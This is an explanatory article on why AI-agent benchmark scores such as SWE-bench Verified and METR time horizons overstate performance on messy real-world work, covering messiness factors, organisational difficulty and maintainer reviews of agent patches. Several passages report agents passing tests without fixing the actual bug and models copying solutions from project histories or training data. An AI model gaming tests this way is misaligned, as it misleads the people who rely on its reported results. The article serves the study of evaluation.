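# The gap between clean benchmark tasks and messy real-world work in measuring AI agents

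## What does a benchmark measure when it tests an AI agent?

An AI agent is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that works in a loop, choosing an action, carrying it out with a tool and taking in the result until it stops. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the best public agents could succeed about half the time on technical tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That same month, a Stockholm café managed by an AI agent was still not making a profit. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many of those days the fees for running the model matched or exceeded sales.

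The 27-hour figure comes from a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule that researchers use to compare models. Nobody fixed the café's tasks in advance. An agent might do well on the benchmark and badly at the café partly because of how benchmark builders choose and score their tasks.

### The agent and its harness

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text, so it cannot open a file or send an order to a supplier. Engineers therefore connect it to ordinary software, called a harness or scaffold. This software gives the model tools, memory and instructions, runs the commands it writes, and returns the output to it.

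SWE-agent, a harness for programming work, is a typical case. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) describes its file viewer, which shows 100 lines at a time, its editor, which checks code for errors, and its search tool. These tools shift scores a great deal. The model GPT-4o solved 23% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a well-known programming benchmark, in SWE-agent and 33.2% in a different harness, Agentless. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) reports that the older GPT-4 scored from 2.7% to 28.3% on a related set of problems, depending on the harness.

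So a score reflects both the model and its harness. The default view of SWE-bench's public leaderboard compares models that were all run in the same harness. This makes the comparison fair, but it doesn't show how any of the models would perform in the harness a business would build.

### One task from start to finish

For about a year and a half, AI developers routinely reported their scores on SWE-bench Verified when they released a model. The benchmark is drawn from *SWE-bench*, a set of 2,294 software problems that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected from 12 popular open-source projects written in Python. The best model they tested solved 1.96% of the problems.

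Every task is based on a real event. For example, a user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, found that a function named kernS crashed on the expression (2\*x)/(x-1), and filed an issue (a public bug report) on the code-hosting site GitHub. The project later accepted a fix that included a test, a line of code that calls kernS on the same expression and checks that the answer is right.

The benchmark's builders then copied the whole SymPy codebase as it stood before the fix, and set the fix and its test aside. The agent receives this copy and the text of the issue. It usually searches for the function, reads the code around it, perhaps reproduces the crash, and then edits one or more files. Those edits together are its patch.

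An automatic grader, a program that marks work without human judgment, applies the patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group, which includes the kernS test, failed on the old code and should pass once the bug is fixed. The second group passed on the old code and should still pass, which checks that the patch hasn't broken something else. The agent does not see the tests it has to pass. It must pass all of them to solve the problem, and there is no partial credit.

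"Verified" refers to a round of human screening. OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 of the original problems, with three people on each, and dropped a problem if any of the three found a serious fault. The developers flagged 38.3% for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a correct solution. In one such problem, a user of the machine-learning library scikit-learn had complained that a setting had no effect. The hidden test required a warning worded exactly as the project's programmers had agreed in a discussion the agent could not read. The screening removed 68.3% of the problems, and 500 of the remainder became the new benchmark.

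This made the test fairer, but it also removed much of the ordinary confusion of software work, where engineers routinely receive unclear requests with unstated requirements. Most of the remaining problems were small. The screeners estimated that around 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour, and Brand and Denain found only three out of 500 with an estimate above four hours.

### What the format settles in advance

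Before an agent starts on the kernS bug, other people have set the goal and checked that the issue and the code contain enough information to reach it. The agent works on a private copy, so it can change any file without asking permission. Nothing else changes while it works. No colleague edits the same function, and the user who reported the crash does not write back to say that the real problem is elsewhere. Success depends only on whether the patch passes a set of tests, which apply the same standard to every patch.

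Designers have good reasons to build benchmarks this way. One is repeatability. METR, the research non-profit behind the 27-hour figure, runs each agent six times on every task, for roughly 1,000 runs in all, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. If the setting changed between runs, METR could not easily tell whether a model scored higher because of ability or chance. Another reason is cost, because a program can mark a thousand attempts that would be very expensive to have a panel of experts mark. The third is fairness. METR times human professionals on the same tasks, usually with the same instructions, and a person who has never seen the project can compete on equal terms only if the task is self-contained.

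An automatic judge can still be wrong, and it will repeat the same mistake every time. For OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, chosen because one of the company's models did not reliably solve them. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 problems, had serious flaws. That is 16% of the whole benchmark, well above the 5% to 10% that Brand and Denain had estimated the year before. In one problem, the tests call a new function named get_annotation, but the issue never mentions that name, so a correct patch that uses any other name fails.

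OpenAI also found that every leading model it tested could reproduce the original fix, or details of the problem text, for some of the tasks, because this material was in their training data. Flawed tests lower scores and memorized answers raise them, so it is hard to tell whether the best result of early 2026, 80.9%, is too high or too low. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark. Even a sound test only checks what its writer thought to check, and a project's maintainers might still decline to merge a patch that passes.

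### The time horizon

A score such as "solved 80% of the problems" means little to somebody who does not know the problems. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) proposed a more intuitive unit, the time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task. It measures task difficulty rather than how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

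To find it, Kwa and colleagues assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A three-second one asks which of four files is a shell script; a 56-minute one asks for a program that converts data from one format to another, with the rules to be worked out from examples; an eight-hour one asks for a large speed-up of a program that tests trading strategies. Skilled professionals attempted most of the tasks, and the researchers took the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each. Agents then attempted every task about eight times. Finally the researchers fitted a curve to each agent's successes and failures:

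P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and b is the slope, which controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the two logarithms cancel, exp(0) is 1, and the chance of success is one half, which matches the definition of h.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 0.6, and a task takes a person 240 minutes. The task is two doublings longer than the horizon, so the difference of the logarithms is −2, the exponent is 1.2, and the chance of success is 1/(1 + 3.32), or about 23%. On a 15-minute task, the same agent would succeed about 77% of the time. It would reach 80% on tasks of around 12 minutes, a fifth of its 60-minute horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real agents, whose 80% horizons were four to six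 times shorter than their 50% horizons.

That matters to anyone who wants to delegate work to an agent. In a January 2026 note for METR, one of the paper's main authors pointed out that some tasks are worth automating only at a success rate of 98% or more. On the invented curve above, 98% corresponds to tasks of about 40 seconds. Such figures are unreliable because the curve has too few parameters to fit well at its extremes. By the note's estimate, measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks at each length.

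A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance on any single task can be much higher or lower. METR gives the example of GPT-5, a 2025 model with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours. On tasks near that length, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Repeated attempts would help only with the mixed group.

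The estimates are also rough. METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, a late-2025 model, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. This is partly because there are few long tasks. In January 2026 METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks and raised the number that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, but by May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on that collection. The 27-hour figure is based on newer and harder tasks.

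The human times are also a weak point. METR (2026) estimated in March that correcting for noise in them might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. But *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026), found that counting the failed human attempts, which METR leaves out, raises horizons by 28% to 47%. The curve also assumes that each doubling of human time adds the same difficulty for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that this fails between 2 and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

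### Why eight hours on the test is not a working day

Even if all these numbers were exact, an eight-hour horizon would not mean that an agent can do half of what a professional does in a day, as METR says explicitly. The people METR times are closer to new hires or freelance contractors than to established staff, because they start without knowing the project. In a small experiment that Kwa and colleagues ran, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers to fix issues in METR's own code, and the agents' success rates matched what the contractors' times would predict. At those ratios, eight hours of a contractor's work is equivalent to about 27 to 96 minutes of a maintainer's.

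METR's other reasons concern the kind of work. Its tasks come from a few technical fields, and horizons differ widely between fields. The January note for METR put horizons 40 to 100 times lower on tasks where an agent has to operate a computer by looking at the screen than on software tasks. Most jobs also involve other people, and no program can score whether the work has gone well.

These are all questions of external validity, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. A benchmark may measure performance on its own tasks perfectly and still have very little external validity. One limit is narrow coverage. Django, a toolkit for building websites, supplies nearly half the problems in SWE-bench Verified, and five projects supply more than 80%. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (2026) finds a systematic mismatch across agent benchmarks between the areas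 where developers test agents and the areas where people work and earn.

Scores can also be misleading about the tasks a benchmark does cover. As *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out, an agent may fail because the harness cut it off too soon, or because a pop-up window blocked it on a website. A low score may then reflect an obstacle that a better set-up would remove. Conversely, an agent may pass with a result that is correct but too poor in quality for any company to use.

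Kwa and colleagues tried to check external validity by rating their longer tasks on how closely they resembled messy real-world work. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones but improved on them about as fast as on the tidier ones. If that pattern extends to ordinary jobs, a benchmark could badly overstate how well agents do those jobs and still accurately measure how fast they are improving. That is far from certain, because a program could score even the messiest tasks, and none of them required the agent to deal with another person.

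## What makes real work messier than a benchmark task?

People who use agents often call real work "messy". That word is too vague to measure, but researchers have tried to quantify messiness in three ways. METR scored individual tasks on a list of awkward features. A group from Copenhagen Business School and the company Mercor examined how much a task depends on other people. A team at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford compared the subjects of benchmark tasks with the jobs Americans hold.

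### A list of 16 awkward features

For METR's original study of time horizons, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 yes-or-no features, called messiness factors. They looked for features that tend to make real tasks harder than METR's own and that seemed likely to affect an agent's success. A task's messiness score is the number of these factors it has.

Some of the factors concern the consequences of mistakes. A task counts as allowing irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of permanently damaging the result during the first half of the work. Mistakes in programming tasks are usually reversible, since an agent that breaks its copy of the code can go back to an earlier version. Separate factors cover tasks that are hard to reset, use up a limited resource, or have an opponent who exploits weak play. In one of METR's tasks, for example, the agent has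 to guess a hidden mathematical function, and every probe of the function uses up some of a limited resource.

The setting can also make work messier. Conditions may change even when the agent does nothing, the agent may have to coordinate with others in real time, and it may be hard to tell what the agent caused. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a large computer system that occasionally slows down for reasons the agent hasn't been told. If a slowdown follows one of the agent's changes, the cause may be that change, heavy traffic, or chance.

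The goal can be messy too. A program may be unable to score the result, the instructions may not specify how to weigh competing aims, and the agent may have no easy way to check its answer. A result can also match the wording of a request but miss its purpose. For example, an agent told to train a good small language model could reach the accuracy target with a model that nobody would want to use because it takes a minute to produce each fragment of a word.

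The remaining five factors are about the work itself:

- it comes from real life and is not a simplified version;
- the agent has to find out things it could not know in advance;
- an unusual constraint makes an otherwise routine job difficult;
- the agent has to modify itself or build itself a new tool;
- the agent has to make itself permanently better at a wide range of tasks.

The last two are rare in ordinary jobs, so most work can score 14 at most.

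Two METR contractors and one researcher labelled the messiness of the roughly 100 tasks in METR's collection that take a person a minute or more. The average messiness score was 3.2, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimated that writing a good research paper, a fairly common piece of professional work, would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper.

### How much messiness lowers success

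Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so a simple comparison would mix the effect of messiness with the effect of length. Kwa and colleagues therefore predicted the success rate on each task from its length alone, then measured how far the actual rate was above or below that prediction. Each additional point of messiness was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower relative to the prediction.

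Suppose two tasks each take a person an hour, but one scores 2 for messiness and the other scores 5. If agents succeed on the first 60% of the time, their expected success rate on the second is about 36%, even though both tasks have the same place on the time-horizon scale. But messiness scores explained only about a quarter of the variation left after adjusting for length, so they predict agents' success on any single task poorly.

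The straight line is also only a rough summary, and it makes no sense far outside the range of the data. A research paper with a messiness score of 15 is almost 12 points messier than METR's average task. The line would predict a success rate about 96 percentage points lower, which is below zero for most agents.

Kwa and colleagues think the 8-point figure may be too high. They picked the factors partly because the agents of the time seemed to struggle with them, and they expected every factor to make a task harder. They also warn that the scores may work less well for models released long before or after the study. The best model they tested had a time horizon of under two hours, so the figure may not hold for current agents.

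More seriously, several of the factors hardly occur in METR's tasks. The tasks are scored automatically and involve no other people, which rules out some factors. Few tasks involve a scarce resource, and very few penalize a single mistake. The 8-point average must therefore come mostly from the other factors, so we can't learn much from it about features that matter a great deal in a shop or an office. The scoring also weights every factor equally, so a chance to do irreversible damage adds no more to the score than an unusual constraint.

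Messiness can even help an agent. In one METR task, the agent has to find a fact in a folder of research papers, with instructions to look in "the AR report". Kwa and colleagues made a messier version by replacing the folder names with random numbers, giving the files meaningless names and removing the report's name from the instructions. People took 53 minutes on average instead of 24, but the model o1 succeeded 50% of the time instead of 34%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact words "AR report", found nothing because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without that hint, it searched more widely. This is one task and one model, but it shows that human intuition about what makes a task harder doesn't always apply to agents.

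*Against the METR graph*, an essay in the online AI publication Transformer, argues that METR gave these results too little prominence. No model in the study succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. The essay says there is a strong case for making that the headline result, since METR itself regards the messier tasks as closer to real work.

This complaint about emphasis is reasonable, but the low 30% success rate reflects length as well as messiness, because the messier tasks are longer on average. No task scored above 8 for messiness, so even the messier half is less messy than work such as writing a research paper.

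The mix of tidy and messy tasks also affects the time horizon. In March 2026 METR described the choice of tasks as the most important source of uncertainty in its estimates, ahead of any choice about how to analyse the data. The set of tasks is small, so the estimates depend on which kinds of task happen to be common at each task length.

### Difficulty that comes from the organisation

METR's list only partly captures how much established staff know that newcomers don't. In Kwa and colleagues' comparison of contractors with maintainers, one problem required simple comments in ten files. A regular maintainer, who knew the project and its conventions, finished it in less than five minutes, while an outside contractor took about an hour and a half. Agents failed in all of their roughly 30 attempts.

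*Harder Than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) treats this as one case of a more general distinction between technical and organisational difficulty. Technical difficulty is what remains when a worker already has a clear goal, the necessary information and the authority to act. Organisational difficulty arises when the worker has to get those things from other people, or from systems that other people control.

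Their main example is a human resources employee who has to fix colleagues' service dates after a merger. A service date is the date from which an employer counts a person's length of employment, and it can affect benefits such as pensions. The calculation may be trivial, but the rules and facts may be scattered among a staff handbook, the merger agreement, an outside consultant, the company that administers the benefits and former employees. Some of these sources may contradict each other, and some of the information may be confidential. Whom the employee asks first also matters, because a deadline is approaching.

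The two kinds of difficulty can vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Technically easy | Technically hard |
|---|---|---|
| **Organisationally hard** | Fixing service dates after a merger | Designing a clinical trial for a new drug |
| **Organisationally easy** | Reading current stock levels from a company's software | Solving an engineering problem from a complete specification |

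Most benchmarks have become harder by moving from left to right along the bottom row. A task's row depends on how much coordination it needs, not simply on how many people are involved. Two people who must keep adjusting to each other's work may need more coordination than twenty who work separately.

Barres and colleagues used organisation theory to describe the conditions around a task along six dimensions, then checked how many of 522 prominent benchmarks include each one.

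| Dimension | What it covers | Benchmarks that include it |
|---|---|---|
| Information structure | Whether the necessary knowledge lies with other people, is contradictory or is hard to put into words | 66 |
| Environmental dynamism | Whether relevant conditions change during the work | 45 |
| Incentive structure | Whether other people want a different outcome, and whether the worker faces rewards or penalties | 44 |
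| Temporal structure | Deadlines, waiting times and the order in which things must happen | 34 |
| Authority structure | Who may request, decide, approve or overrule | 27 |
| Task interdependence | Whether one person's work depends on another's | 19 |

Some of this overlaps with METR's list, which also includes a changing environment and opponents with their own aims. Permission is the clearest addition, because none of METR's 16 factors covers whether the agent needs somebody's approval.

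The 522 benchmarks came from two public indices, from papers that leading conferences had singled out, and from the results that AI companies report when they release models. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, read each benchmark's paper or web page and recorded, for each dimension, whether the builders mention it, claim that their benchmark includes it, or measure it separately. The model had to support every positive answer with a quotation, and Barres and colleagues dropped any answer whose quotation did not appear in the source.

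Benchmark builders mention at least one dimension for 60% of the 522 benchmarks, but they claim to include one for only 23% (118) and measure one for 16%. About half of the 118 include just one. Some tests made from real professional assignments include none, because the agent works alone and receives all the materials at the start. Such work can be realistic and technically hard without being organisationally hard.

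The benchmarks almost entirely omit some common features of office life. Only four require knowledge that colleagues hold, and two involve knowledge that people can't easily put into words. All 27 benchmarks with an authority structure deal with formal authority, the official right to decide, and in 11 of them this is just a written policy the agent must follow. None deals with what organisation theorists call real authority, where the manager signs but somebody better informed effectively makes the decision.

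More benchmarks now include at least one of the six dimensions. Only 1 of the 49 published before 2023 did, compared with 42 of the 129 published in 2026. Part of this increase is because recent versions of the indices favour tests of agents. Barres and colleagues also looked at 523 conference benchmarks that are based on games or have a workplace or social setting, and found that 77% include at least one dimension. So researchers do build such tests, but few become well known.

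The 23% figure depends on how builders describe their benchmarks, so it misses any task that requires an approval they never mention. A second run of the language model on 40 benchmarks agreed with 94% of its original answers about what builders claim, but a model can be consistently wrong. Two of the paper's four authors work for Mercor, which sells evaluation data and would benefit if AI developers decided they needed new kinds of tests. The paper prints its full definitions and most of its instructions to the model, so a sceptic could repeat the exercise.

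More importantly, the study didn't test agents. It shows that most prominent benchmarks leave out organisational difficulty, but not how much worse agents do when that difficulty is present. Measuring that requires an experiment, such as one that adds simulated colleagues to a task and keeps the technical part the same.

### Which jobs the benchmarks cover

A benchmark can also differ from real work in the subjects it covers. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang et al.) compares benchmarks with real work using O\*NET, a US government database of the tasks and activities in 1,016 occupations.

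Wang and colleagues gathered 43 agent benchmarks containing 72,342 tasks. Many of the tasks are near-copies, so they drew a sample of 10,288, adding tasks from each benchmark until further ones contributed little new. They then used GPT-5, a language model, to match each task to the fields of work and the activities it involves. A request to build a budget spreadsheet, for instance, might belong to finance and involve both analysing data and working with computers. People checked a sample of the matches and agreed with about 90% of them. The researchers then compared the results with official figures for employment and pay.

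Computing and mathematics (here mostly programming) dominates the benchmarks but accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management makes up 1.4% of the benchmark examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and law 0.3%.

These three fields are neglected even though most of their work is digital. The study estimates the digital share at 88% for management, which is also one of the most economically valuable fields, and around 70% for each of the other two. Comparisons with total employment are still a little unfair, since they include jobs that software agents can't do, such as laying bricks or cutting hair.

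Benchmarks also cover work activities unevenly. They concentrate on getting information and working with computers, and give very little attention to O\*NET's broad category of "interacting with others", although most jobs involve it. Wang and colleagues examined records of agents' attempts and found that agents did best on self-contained activities such as reasoning and producing output. They did worse at finding information and coordinating with others, even on simpler tasks.

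Wang and colleagues attribute the imbalance to convenience, since programming tasks are easy to specify in writing and easy for a program to check. The same preference for clean tasks appears in METR's collection, and it helps explain why benchmarks so rarely cover people-heavy fields like management.

The focus on programming can reasonably be defended because software is useful in almost every field, so an agent that writes good code could help with many other kinds of work. The percentages also need care, because each benchmark's weight depends on its number of tasks in the sample, not on how much developers rely on it. A small test that every AI company reports can therefore count for less than a large one that most of them ignore.

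Strong results in one field are a poor guide to performance in another. In an extreme example, METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a 2025 model, at only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

Adding more management tasks would not automatically make benchmarks messier, because a management task can have a single right answer and a programming task can require the consent of five departments. Wang and colleagues could not capture this difference. They note that a task's complexity depends on how many steps it has, how the steps depend on each other and how much conditions change, but they measured only the number of steps because the other two are hard to judge from a benchmark's written description.

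### Scoring one ordinary job

Reordering stock for a small café illustrates how these measures work in practice. In this example, an agent orders milk, bread and coffee several times a week from two suppliers, each with a daily cut-off time. It has a fixed budget, and the owner must approve any order above a certain amount. The barista counts what is in the fridge and knows the customers. O\*NET places food service managers, who do this sort of work, in the management family.

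The table below applies METR's factors to a month of this work. The judgments are illustrative, and another person might score a few of them differently.

| METR factor | Present? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Real-life source | Yes | This is a complete job, not a simplified exercise |
| Limited resource | Yes | Money spent on milk that goes sour is gone |
| Hard to reset | Yes | The café can't send back yesterday's bread |
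| Irreversible mistakes | Yes | A missed cut-off can mean a morning without bread |
| Exploited weakness | Arguable | A supplier may charge more if the agent never compares prices |
| Changing environment | Yes | Customers keep buying while the agent plans |
| Unclear cause and effect | Yes | A bad week may be due to the order or to the rain |
| Real-time coordination | Arguable | Messages are usually enough, but a failed delivery needs a quick response |
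| No fully automatic score | Arguable | A program can calculate profit but not the goodwill of regular customers |
| Unstated scoring | Yes | Nobody has said how much waste is acceptable to avoid an empty shelf |
| Purpose beyond the wording | Yes | Buying 100 litres would satisfy "never run out of milk" |
| No way to check the answer | Yes | Only later sales show whether the order was right |
| Information seeking | Yes | The agent has to find out what is in the fridge |
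| Novel situation | No | The work is routine |
| Self-modification | No | The agent can use the tools it has |
| Self-improvement | No | The job does not call for it |

The total is between 10 and 13, well above anything in METR's collection and within the range that Kwa and colleagues gave for a research paper. The score counts the ways in which a job departs from test conditions, not how much skill it requires. Ordering milk is easier than writing a research paper, and most people could learn to do it in a few weeks.

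All six organisational dimensions are present too. The tasks are interdependent, because the order depends on the barista's count and the barista's next shift depends on the order. The agent needs information that the barista holds, such as that a choir comes in after its Thursday rehearsal, and the stock list may not match what is in the fridge. Large orders need the owner's approval. Cut-off times and delivery delays give the work a temporal structure. Suppliers would like to sell more than the café needs, and demand changes with the weather. If the owner ran the café alone, no approval would be needed and the work would depend much less on other people, but the rest would remain.

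A benchmark builder could easily turn this job into a clean task. The agent would receive a table of current stock, a daily sales forecast, a price list and a formula for the cost of waste and empty shelves. A program would then compare the agent's order with the best possible one. The arithmetic would be much the same as in the café, but the messiness score would fall to about zero and none of the six dimensions would remain.

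## Would professionals accept work that passes an automatic test, and does it save them time?

When a job is turned into a clean benchmark task, a program usually replaces the person who would judge the work. In a study published in March 2026, METR took patches that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified and asked maintainers of the projects whether they would merge them into the official code. The study kept the clean tasks and changed little else, so it isolates one difference between benchmarks and real work, which is who decides whether the result is good enough.

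### Four maintainers and 296 patches

METR recruited four active maintainers by cold email. Two work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one on pytest (a software testing tool). Together these projects supply 95 of the benchmark's 500 problems. The patches came from five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.

The maintainers reviewed 296 of these patches on GitHub, much as they would review any contribution. They either accepted a patch or requested changes and gave a main reason. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it, though AI-written code has recognizable patterns and some maintainers may have guessed. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which helped the agents because contributors normally have to supply tests.

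The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches, the original fixes that the projects had merged, mixed in with the agents' work. They accepted only about 68% of them. They rated around 85% of the human patches as at least four-fifths of the way to being mergeable, so most of the rejected ones must have been close, with reviewers differing over the last details.

A raw acceptance rate is hard to interpret because it reflects the strictness of the reviewer as well as the quality of the patch. METR therefore divided every acceptance rate by 68%, the share of already-merged human patches that the maintainers accepted. If the maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted score is 34/68, or 50%, which means they accept its patches half as often as the human ones. The automatic scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

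After this adjustment, maintainers' acceptance rate averaged 24.2 percentage points below the automatic scores (standard error 2.7). Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. Together, these figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of the problems and that maintainers would accept their work on about 23% before the adjustment and 33% after it.

The adjustment is sensible, but it depends on 47 patches, and METR's margin of error doesn't include the uncertainty in the 68%. With a sample of that size, the 68% could easily be off by 13 points in either direction, which alone would put the gap anywhere from about 16 to 30 points. The gap also varied by project, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so we can't tell whether these differences come from the projects or the reviewers.

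METR also used the results to estimate time horizons, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes based on the tests and about 8 minutes based on the maintainers' judgments. This ratio looks much larger than the gap in success rates because success on this benchmark falls slowly as tasks get longer, so a modest drop in the success rate shortens the horizon considerably. Both horizons are rough estimates because the benchmark has very few long tasks.

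### Why the maintainers said no

Maintainers rejected some working patches because they were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. More seriously, other rejected patches broke different parts of the program, and some passed every test without fixing the reported problem.

The mix of outcomes changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted far more patches from Claude 3.7 Sonnet than from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but they also found more that passed the tests without properly solving the problem. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on Claude 3.7 Sonnet's acceptance rate, but it made progress on many problems where the older model had failed the tests, producing patches whose only fault was code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 but wrote noticeably worse code.

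An automatic score can miss improvement as well as exaggerate ability. In the maintainers' three projects, Claude Opus 4 had 60 patches that passed the tests and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, which looks like almost no progress, but the maintainers saw a clearer difference between the two models.

Over the whole period, however, METR found that adjusted acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic scores, which would mean the gap is growing. The evidence for this trend is weak, and much weaker than the evidence for the gap's size. The estimate has a standard error of 5.5 points and is based on only five models. When METR kept only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the trend was reversed.

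### First drafts against finished work

METR cautions that the agents may be capable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually submits a draft, reads the maintainers' comments and revises it. The 47 human patches had already passed the projects' own review, so the study compares agents' first drafts with people's finished work. The maintainers might have rejected many human first drafts too.

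METR's *Research Update* (August 2025), an earlier and smaller comparison, gives some idea of how far the drafts were from being usable. Researchers gave 18 problems from two large open-source projects to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The human solutions took the projects' own developers an average of 1.3 hours and changed an average of over 500 lines of code, compared with about 17 in the later study's sample.

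The agent passed the human-written tests on 38% of the problems. METR's researchers then manually reviewed 15 of its patches, checking whether the code worked and assessing its documentation, formatting, tests and general quality. None was ready to merge. The agent hadn't written adequate tests for any of the four patches that passed the human-written ones, and three of those four had poor documentation.

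One task was to write a function that cuts out part of a text without splitting an emoji, which a computer may store as several characters. The agent's function gave the right results, but it was longer than necessary, repeated unnecessary checks and didn't use an existing function that did part of the job. METR estimated that a person could fix the patch in 15 minutes.

Many of these faults look fixable with one round of comments. Better instructions might also help, but probably not enough for that model. METR had told the agent to run the projects' formatting checks before submitting, and 11 of the 15 patches still had formatting problems.

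The other obvious objection to the maintainer study is its age. Its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since then. The closest thing to an update is a benchmark called FrontierCode, described in *Introducing FrontierCode*. Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) released it in June for Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks based on their own projects and specified what would make them refuse a patch. Software applies these criteria, with a language model judging matters such as style. A patch that breaks any essential rule scores zero, and the rest earn a weighted share of the remaining points.

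The agents receive the project's guidelines with each task, so they have been told what the maintainers expect. Claude Opus 4.8, the best model tested, scored 51.8% on the full set, 34.3% on the hardest 100 tasks and 13.4% on the hardest 50, which implies a score of about 87% on the easiest 50. These are scores on a marking scheme, not acceptance rates, so they can't be compared with METR's 33%. They do suggest that by mid-2026 the best agents could satisfy maintainers on easier work but usually failed to on the hardest.

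One of the failures shows a problem that maintainers care about but ordinary tests would miss. The task was to send every warning in a program through a single new function. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the rest the old way. Users would see the same message, but if a programmer later changed the new function to write warnings to a file, only the first line would be saved.

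### When the grader rejects good work

Automatic graders can also reject correct work. Most of the flaws OpenAI found in its audit of SWE-bench Verified were in tests that can do this. In 35.5% of the 138 problems it examined, the tests require details of the solution that the problem never mentions. In another 18.8%, they check for things nobody asked for. One SymPy problem, for example, describes a single fault in a function for solving equations, but its tests come from a fix for three faults. Agents often repaired the fault described and failed because of the other two.

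METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. If some of those patches were good enough to accept, the true acceptance rate is higher than METR's figure, and the gap between the test pass rate and the acceptance rate is smaller than METR reported.

METR checked whether the automatic test rejects good work by having maintainers review 31 patches that had failed it, covering 27 problems. They found that the test had rejected good work on only one of the 27, and correcting for that rate made little difference to METR's results. However, the patches were not a random sample, and the problems that OpenAI's audit found flawed make up 16% of the benchmark.

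For a rough upper limit on the effect, assume that bad tests wrongly failed the agents on that whole 16%, and that maintainers would have accepted those patches as often as the ones that passed. Under these generous assumptions, adjusted acceptance would rise by about 9 points and the gap would shrink from 24 points to about 15. Bad tests could therefore explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it. They also can't explain why maintainers accepted only about 40% of the agents' patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the human ones.

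Newer benchmarks have not solved the problem. OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken, and the company withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were too strict, and others were so lax that they passed incomplete work. Human reviewers judged the tests too lax in 9.4% of tasks, while a review led by AI agents put the figure at 4.1%.

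If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones. It may do so because the tests are lax or because it copies solutions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

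OpenAI attributes the faulty tasks to the messiness of the original work. Developers wrote the bug reports and tests for one another, often in the middle of long discussions, and a test only had to check the particular fix they had agreed on. When a benchmark builder removes the discussion, the bug report and the tests don't always match.

### Developers who were slower than they thought

A patch that no maintainer would accept can still be useful if fixing it is quicker than starting from scratch. In its August 2025 comparison, METR estimated that patches that passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time a person had taken to do the whole job. The average for all 15 patches was 42 minutes. These are rough estimates by people outside the projects, but they suggest that an agent's draft could save a lot of time. But a developer also has to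 write the instructions, wait for the result and work out what is wrong with it, and only a trial can show whether any saving is left.

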